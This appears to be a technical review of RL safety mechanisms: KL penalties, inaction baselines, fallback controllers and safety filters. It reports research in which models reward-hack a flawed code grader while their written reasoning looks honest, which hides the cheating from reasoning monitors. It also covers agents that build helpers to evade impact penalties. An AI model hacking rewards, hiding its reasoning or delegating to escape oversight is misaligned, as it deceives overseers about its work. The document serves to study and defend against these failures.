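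The comparison isn't quite fair to the KL penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune its coefficient for these tests. They also didn't tune the strength of gradient regularisation, and the results for the larger model appear to come from single runs. They warn that their method could favour a wrong answer if its reward is flat. The method also lacks the information a good reference contains about which behaviour is unacceptable, so it doesn't replace a reference meant to keep particular actions rare.

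### Who has dropped the KL penalty

According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty in reasoning training with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Liu and colleagues cite four more projects that argue for removing it: DAPO, VAPO, DeepCoder and Skywork Open Reasoner. *DeepTool* (2026), a more recent example, trains a model to use tools while reasoning. It gives a formula for the penalty but sets the coefficient to zero, so readers need to check the coefficient as well as the formula. These published recipes don't show what companies with unpublished methods do.

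Liu and colleagues think the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, which change a lot as they learn to reason. Their own starting model could already write coherent reasoning. Without a penalty, the variety of its answers fell sharply early in training, and even a coefficient of 0.0001 lessened the drop. But other methods that encourage variety also worked, so this result supports the penalty as a training aid rather than as a safeguard.

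Most of these recipes still clip the updates, which removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set ratio in one update. Clipping compares the policy with the recent copy that generated the training responses, so it works like a reference that engineers reset almost constantly. It therefore doesn't limit the total distance from the original model. If a token's probability could rise by 20% per update, it could rise about 9,100-fold in 50 updates.

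### Does reinforcement learning stay close anyway?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that policies often stay near their starting models even without a KL penalty, so dropping the penalty may matter less. They used reinforcement learning without the penalty to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They also fine-tuned the same models on example answers. For a similar gain on the new task, reinforcement learning left performance on earlier tasks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it substantially.

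A model's divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, was a good predictor of how much it forgot, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments. Reinforcement learning seems to have an advantage because it learns from the model's own outputs. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well. In the image experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's behaviour worked even better.

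Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always pass. That policy can still hack the reward. Suppose the starting model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and passes by cheating 1% of the time. The closest policy that always passes keeps this 20-to-1 ratio, so it cheats in 4.8% of its responses. If the starting model never solves the problem honestly but passes by cheating once in 10,000 attempts, the closest policy that always passes cheats every time.

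The model in the judge experiment also learned from its own outputs, and without a penalty its accuracy fell to 1.9%. Shenfeld and colleagues tested knowledge and skills, not whether models exploit a faulty grader, and they don't know whether their results hold for the largest models.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested safety more directly in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They gave five sets of harmful requests to Qwen models trained on maths or programming by reinforcement learning with automatic checks. They report that the training improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety. This is encouraging for ordinary chatbots, but a model that refuses harmful requests may still complete a task dishonestly.

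Cho and colleagues' theory shows why the task matters. They prove that, at the optimum, a KL-penalised policy is exactly as safe as its reference if success at the task is statistically independent of safety. Suppose instead that a model uses a cautious approach 90% of the time, which is always safe and succeeds at half its tasks, and a reckless approach 10% of the time, which is never safe but succeeds at 70%. Under their theory, use of the reckless approach rises to 12% with a beta of 1 and 45% with a beta of 0.1. At a beta of 0.1, their worst-case bound gives no protection, because it allows the safety rate to change by more than 100 percentage points.

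Independence is fairly plausible for a maths problem, but much less so for an agent that can finish sooner by skipping a security check. Dropping the KL penalty therefore seems reasonable when a reliable rule checks the answers and developers repeat their safety tests. When the grader is a learned model, developers should keep the penalty or use another tested safeguard.

### Inaction baselines for long-running agents

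Impact penalties have a similar problem when an agent works for months. Suppose an agent orders stock for a shop, and its inaction baseline starts on the agent's first day. After a year, the baseline is a shop that has ordered nothing since that day and has probably closed. The penalty then counts an open, well-stocked shop as a large side effect. In the earlier conveyor-belt example, an agent that kept the rescued vase for 1,000 steps would incur a penalty of 200 on a task worth 1.

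The baseline also becomes harder to estimate. If an unforeseen event has a 1% chance each day of making the simulated shop permanently wrong, the chance that one will do so within a year is 97%. A starting-state baseline needs no simulation, but it gives the agent more reasons to interfere as other people change the shop.

The stepwise inaction baseline doesn't become outdated in this way, but it gives the agent no credit for repairing damage it did earlier, as the open-door example showed. A reasonable compromise is to restart an ordinary inaction baseline periodically, such as once a month, after a person inspects the shop and approves its condition. The agent then has a reason to undo harmful changes made since the last inspection, but not to undo a year of useful work.

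Restarting the baseline can hide harm that hasn't appeared yet. Suppose the agent has cancelled the shop's insurance, and nobody notices during the inspection before the restart. The new baseline has no insurance either, so the uninsured loss from a later fire wouldn't count as the agent's doing. Before each restart, engineers should review the agent's recent actions and simulate their likely consequences.

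### Fallbacks for an older vehicle, load or environment

The safety proof for a fallback controller still holds if engineers replace the advanced controller, but it doesn't cover changes to the vehicle. The earlier example assumed that the fallback could brake at 5 m/s². If a load makes the vehicle 25% heavier and the braking force stays the same, it can brake at only 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the decision module should now switch to the fallback about 53.5 m from the obstacle, but the old rule still switches at 43.2 m. In the worst case, the vehicle would reach the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even if the fallback worked as designed.

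Other changes can have the same effect. Worn brakes or a wet road lengthen the stopping distance, and a more powerful motor lets the vehicle gain more speed before the fallback takes over. A new neural network might slow down a shared computer and lengthen the decision cycle, so the fallback takes over too late.

Checking the fallback's plans at run time helps only if the simulator has been updated to reflect the change. A simulator still set to 5 m/s² would pass plans that the heavier vehicle can't carry out. Engineers can detect some of these problems by comparing the predicted and measured deceleration whenever the vehicle brakes. But they can learn little about emergency stops from gentle braking, so they also need occasional full-strength tests.

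A fallback can become outdated even if the vehicle stays the same. Waymo's remote checks at dark traffic signals, for example, suited its small early fleet but not hundreds of cars in a power cut. Similarly, an older language model used as a fallback may be vulnerable to attacks discovered after its last safety tests.

### When to refresh and what to re-test

For a KL penalty, engineers should decide in advance how far the policy may move over the whole run. If they want the overall protection of a beta of 2 and plan four rounds, the formula gives a beta of 8 for each round. Running more rounds than planned would weaken the protection.

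The new reference should be a saved copy of the policy that has passed the safety tests, which may not be the latest copy. Engineers should compare its results with those of both the previous reference and the original model. If they accept any new reference whose rate of harmful responses is at most 20% higher than the last one's, the rate after ten resets could be more than six times the original, even though every reference met this limit.

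| What has happened | What to do | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Task scores have stalled and the KL penalty dominates the loss | Consider a reset to a saved copy that passes the tests | Harmful responses from that copy, and its divergence from the original model |
| The divergence has suddenly risen | Pause training and keep the old reference | Whether the highest-scoring responses are really good |
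| Engineers have changed the prompts, tools or grader | Keep the reference only if it passes again | The reference alone in the new setting, and how the grader scores its bad responses |
| A person has approved the results of an agent's work | Restart the inaction baseline from the current state | Likely delayed effects of the agent's recent actions |
| The vehicle is heavier or faster, or brakes less well | Restrict its speed and load until engineers have recalculated the recoverable set | Emergency stops with the heaviest load on the worst permitted surface |
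| Engineers have replaced the advanced controller | Keep the fallback if the rest of the system is unchanged | The length of the decision cycle, and how often the fallback takes over |
| The fleet has grown or moved to a new area | Delay further expansion | The fallback in many vehicles at once, with the staff and roads available there |

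## Testing whether the agent can game the reference

A learned policy may be able to game even a safe, up-to-date reference by satisfying the comparison while defeating its purpose, as in offsetting. Each of the three methods makes a different comparison, so each needs its own test.

### Honest reasoning followed by a hack

Reasoning models generate written reasoning before they answer, and developers often read it to check for cheating. A KL penalty usually applies to this reasoning as well as the answer, which can make the check less useful.

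*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute (AISI), March 2026) repeats an Anthropic experiment with open-weight models, using two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The models trained on hard programming problems with a grader that had three known flaws. One let a program pass by exiting before the tests ran. The system prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. A response earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for laying out its reasoning in the right format.

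They tried betas of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and every model learned to hack under most of these settings. Zhao and colleagues' KL penalty had prevented hacking, probably because their model never discovered the exploit, but here the prompt revealed it.

The penalty did change what Olmo 32B wrote before it hacked. At a beta of 0.02, its reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem, but the code then used a hack. Golechha and colleagues call such reasoning unfaithful because it doesn't match the output. They saw the same pattern in a pair of runs with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model but didn't claim that the penalty caused it, because they hadn't repeated the runs with other random seeds.

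A follow-up by UK AISI in June 2026 did repeat them. Over three seeds, Olmo 32B's reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty than without it. With one run per setting, about 70% of Qwen2.5-32B's reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

#### Why the penalty might do this

The team currently hypothesises that the penalty suppresses reasoning about hacks. The reward depends on the code, so a model that can write a hack without planning it first gets no extra reward for writing down a plan. The penalty then favours the sort of reasoning the reference would have written, which is an honest attempt.

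The formula for the optimum shows how this could work. Suppose the reference plans a hack in 1 of every 10,000 responses and carries it out half the time. In its other responses it reasons honestly, but 1 in 1,000 of these still contains a hack.

| What the trained policy always does | Divergence, all tokens | Penalty at beta 0.02 | Divergence, code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the hack, then writes it | 9.9 nats | 0.20 | 0.7 nats |
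| Reasons honestly, then writes the hack | 6.9 nats | 0.14 | 6.9 nats |

Either penalty is tiny compared with the 4 points for passing, so the policy hacks. Hacks with honest-looking reasoning and hacks with open planning earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps their relative odds under the reference, and 20 out of 21 hacks follow honest-looking reasoning. This proportion is the same for any beta above zero. If the odds under the reference were different, the penalty could favour open planning instead.

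The last column suggests applying the penalty only to the code, which in this example would strongly favour open planning. When the AISI team tried this, unfaithful reasoning fell by only about half, so the penalty on reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The model may have a strong habit of writing honest solutions, or it may have memorised the hacks.

There is some evidence for memorisation. A reader commenting on the March post took one of the released models, deleted its reasoning and had it write the answer again. The model hacked in all 20 attempts. The three hacks worked on every problem, so the model had little to figure out. More complicated exploits might require reasoning, in which case the reward would favour writing it down.

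The team also tried subtracting 0.5 points whenever a language-model judge found the reasoning unfaithful. This made nearly all of it faithful, but the model kept hacking. They worry that training against a judge could teach a model to satisfy the judge without being honest.

Models that hacked with faithful reasoning also scored about three times as high on tests of general misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suggested in March that a model that hacks without reasoning about it has memorised a trick, so its other behaviour changes less. That is plausible, but unfaithful reasoning could also hide misalignment from the tests. The March scores for the smaller Olmo model don't show the difference, at 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it.

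Removing the KL penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will be open about cheating. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 without the penalty on a wider range of hackable tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking. Kimi also hacked, but they never saw it announce that it would cheat.

Engineers should therefore look for hacks in the code and its effects before they read the reasoning. They can also repeat the deletion test. If the model still hacks without its reasoning, a monitor that reads only the reasoning gives little protection.

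### A few decisive tokens

A low average KL divergence is also weak evidence that a policy behaves like its reference. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, always finite variant of KL. Over 83% of token positions had almost no divergence from the base model in the version trained with DAPO, a method without a KL penalty, and over 98% did in the version trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe.

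The team then swapped tokens between the models to see which differences mattered. The base model wrote an answer to a competition maths problem, but wherever the two models diverged enough, the trained model chose the next token. They also let the base model choose a few tokens in the trained model's answers.

| AIME 2024 problems | Tokens changed per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
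|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with SimpleRL tokens | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL model with base tokens | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Base model with DAPO tokens | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO model with base tokens | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

On the 2025 problems, 13 tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's own accuracy.

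Most of these changes would not stand out in a KL penalty. Even where the models diverged, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. If training raises such a token's probability from 20% to 80%, it adds 0.83 nats. Thirteen changes of that size in an 850-token answer add up to about 11 nats, or an average of 0.013 nats per token.

The experiment shows that a few plausible word choices can determine the conclusion a long answer reaches. It used maths problems, so it doesn't show that misconduct is equally concentrated. Divergence was highest on average near the beginning of an answer, so that is a good place to look first.

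#### Sentences and plans

Some people who discuss AI safety online suspect that a KL penalty constrains a model's sentences but not its plans. On this view, the penalty prevents gibberish, but a model can still write several well-argued paragraphs that lead naturally to a hack.

Mathematically, this suspicion isn't strictly true. The divergence for a whole response covers everything in it, so a plan that the reference would almost never carry out adds a lot of divergence, however fluent the text is. But an unusual plan may add that divergence only once, when it starts, as happened with the teacher that learned to say nothing, while the reward keeps accumulating. A plan made of ordinary steps may never add much divergence. With the weak penalties now common in reasoning training, the suspicion seems mostly right in practice.

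A useful test is to have people or another model judge each task's outcome without seeing the text that led to it. If outcomes get worse while the text stays close to the reference, the penalty is constraining the text but not the outcomes.

### A helper that acts while the agent does nothing

An agent with an impact penalty might build a second machine to do its work. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* and related posts that this can defeat several impact measures, including attainable utility preservation (AUP).

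In one of his examples, a robot has to press a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain squares that permanently give the robot the power to teleport, which represents becoming dangerously powerful. The auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot starts two moves from the nearest alcove square.

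Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the auxiliary reward is 1. When the robot is two moves from a teleport square, it can attain a reward of 0.9³, or 0.729, by making both moves and teleporting. One step closer, it can attain 0.9², or 0.81, which is 11% more. If lambda is 10, the penalty for that step is 1.1, which is more than the 1 point for pressing the blue button. The penalty therefore works so far, because the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from a square, and never learns to teleport.

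Now give the robot some spare parts. It can build a helper on the spot:

1. While it builds, it stays two moves from the square. Its own attainable reward remains 0.729, so there is no penalty.
2. It switches the helper on and then does nothing.
3. The helper walks to the square, gains the power to teleport and presses the blue button, which earns the robot its reward.

Since the robot did nothing at its last step, the actual state matches the stepwise inaction baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does. This holds for any deviation measure, as long as the environment is deterministic and there are no rollouts.

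#### Does the inaction baseline help?

An inaction baseline that runs from the start includes no helper, so the comparison doesn't break down in the same way. If the deviation measure tracks fixed features of the world, such as air pressure or share prices, it counts changes no matter who makes them, so the agent gains nothing by using a helper.

AUP is more vulnerable because it measures what this particular agent could achieve. In another of Armstrong's grid worlds, the robot starts eight moves from a red button and incurs a penalty whenever it could reach the button in fewer moves. The short route to its goal passes close to the button, so the robot takes a detour of 28 moves. If the robot builds a helper, the helper can take the short route in nine moves, which saves time as long as construction takes fewer than 19.

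The helper can go right up to the red button without a penalty because the robot itself is no closer. This works only if the robot can't give the helper orders. If it could tell the helper to press the button, the helper's position would count towards the robot's own attainable reward. So the robot avoids the penalty in a way the designers didn't intend, by giving up control of a helper that nobody else controls either.

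#### Replies and proposed fixes

Victoria Krakovna, who helped develop relative reachability, replied in the comments that the stepwise baseline is supposed to include inaction rollouts, which would simulate the helper's actions too. She attributed the failure partly to the choice of auxiliary reward, which counted only the robot's own visits to the red button. Designers could add a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed. Only the simulation with the helper would earn that reward, so building the helper would incur a penalty.

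Armstrong answered that this requires a general way to identify a helper, which he thinks may be impossible. Krakovna disagreed, since the system only has to recognise the starting state. She seems right about that reward. His other objection is harder to answer. The penalty for building a helper has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job safely, but the agent is penalised only once for the helper. With rollouts, ordinary work such as steering a car along a winding road can be penalised repeatedly. Building a helper could then be the least penalised way to do anything useful.

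Another proposal is to drop the auxiliary rewards and penalise the agent for becoming better able to earn its own task reward. A helper that limited this ability would also interfere with the task, so the agent would seem to have less reason to build one. Armstrong found that the agent could still avoid the penalty by designing the helper to delay the agent by one turn if construction finishes on time. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn would then have the same value, so building would incur no penalty.

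*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) relies less on the impact penalty. The penalty is one of five separate objectives, alongside deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, telling the truth and doing the task. Strict gaps between the objectives' weights prevent a gain on a lower-ranked objective from making up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that create other agents. This approach seems more promising than looking for an impact measure with no loopholes, but designers would have to learn all five objectives accurately enough.

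These are arguments about idealised agents in small grid worlds, not observations of trained systems, but the software equivalent is quite ordinary. An agent that starts a background script or another agent and then waits has done nothing at its latest step.

To test an impact penalty, designers should give the agent the means to delegate. They can script two runs that end in the same harmful state, one in which the agent causes the harm and one in which a helper does. If the second run has a lower total penalty, the agent can game the measure by delegating.

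### When a policy leans on its shield

A policy can also come to depend on the safeguard that corrects it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested this in six grid worlds where agents couldn't see everything around them. It trained agents for 5,000 episodes. Some had a shield throughout, some never had one, and others lost it after the first 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or gradually. An agent could break the safety rule at most once per episode.

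| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

Agents whose shield was removed all at once broke the rule half as often as agents that never had one, but they had never experienced the consequences of the actions the shield blocked. Removing the shield gradually worked much better. The probability that it applied fell over time, so the agent occasionally took a forbidden action and received the negative reward while the shield still blocked most of the others.

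#### Penalising corrections

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied a simulated drone with a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command just enough to make it safe. The drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. They trained some policies with the filter on and subtracted alpha times the squared size of each correction from the reward. The table shows the average score out of 250 over five training runs, first with the filter on and then with it off.

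| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, alpha 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, alpha 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, alpha 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, alpha 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policies trained at alphas of 0.1, 1 and 10 look almost equally good with the filter on, but the first two could hardly fly without it. Raising alpha from 1 to 10 removed most of this dependence and lowered the filtered score by less than 2%, which seems worthwhile. But the unfiltered scores at alpha 10 varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 50.

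Every drone policy broke the safety limits once the filter was off, even if it scored well, though a larger alpha reduced the number of violations. Penalising corrections therefore makes a policy less dependent on the filter but doesn't replace it.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a system in which a human cancels dangerous actions and the agent loses reward for each cancellation, so it gradually stops proposing such actions. The survey also suggests lifting a shield gradually once the agent's own behaviour is safe.

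#### The case for depending on the filter

Some researchers deliberately make the policy depend on the safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety rules in mind. The filter handles safety, so the policy only has to learn the task. *FAITH* (2026) likewise puts no safety term in the policy's reward and evaluates only the policy and filter together.

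In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to four-legged robots that try to run past each other to a touchdown line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their robots trained with a filter and kept it during matches. In simulation, they won more often than robots trained with any of eight other safe-learning methods, and they were the hardest for an opponent to exploit.

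The proof by Wu and colleagues assumes a perfect filter, which changes every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone, but the filter they used was a learned approximation. If a filter misses one unsafe action in 10,000 and the policy proposes an unsafe action once an hour, the filter will miss one about every 14 months of operation. If the policy relies on the filter and proposes one every second, the filter will miss one in less than three hours. Misses could be even more frequent in practice, because a policy that trains against an imperfect filter has many chances to find the unsafe actions the filter misses.

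Depending on the filter is therefore reasonable if engineers have verified it and it can't be switched off separately. If the filter is learned, or might fail or lag, penalising corrections as well is safer, as Phan and colleagues' pendulum results suggest.

### Signs to monitor

Besides the total and largest per-token KL divergence for each response, engineers should log the divergence of the reasoning and the output separately. In the AISI follow-up, the reasoning tokens diverged much less from the reference when the reasoning was unfaithful. If reward rises and the code diverges further from the reference while the reasoning barely diverges, engineers would have good reason to read the highest-scoring responses.

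For a fallback or shield, evaluators should track the intervention rate, the size of each correction and how close the system came to an unsafe state. A rising rate suggests that the policy is relying on the safeguard. A falling rate is harder to interpret, because the policy may have become safer or may have found situations that the decision module misjudges. A separate sensor can help distinguish the two. If interventions on a delivery robot fall by half but it passes pedestrians as closely as before, the module is probably misjudging some situations.

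For an impact penalty, the equivalent measurements are the penalty per task and the number of scripts, accounts and other agents that the agent has created. A penalty that drops to zero while the agent is still working is suspicious.

**Behaviour with the reference removed.** Engineers can run a controller without its fallback in a simulator and count the violations. For a KL penalty, they can train a copy of the model a little further without the penalty and see how quickly bad behaviour appears, as it did in Soligo and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. For an impact penalty, they can switch the agent off in a test environment and keep watching. Anything that keeps changing the environment is either a delayed effect or a helper, and the penalty should have counted both.
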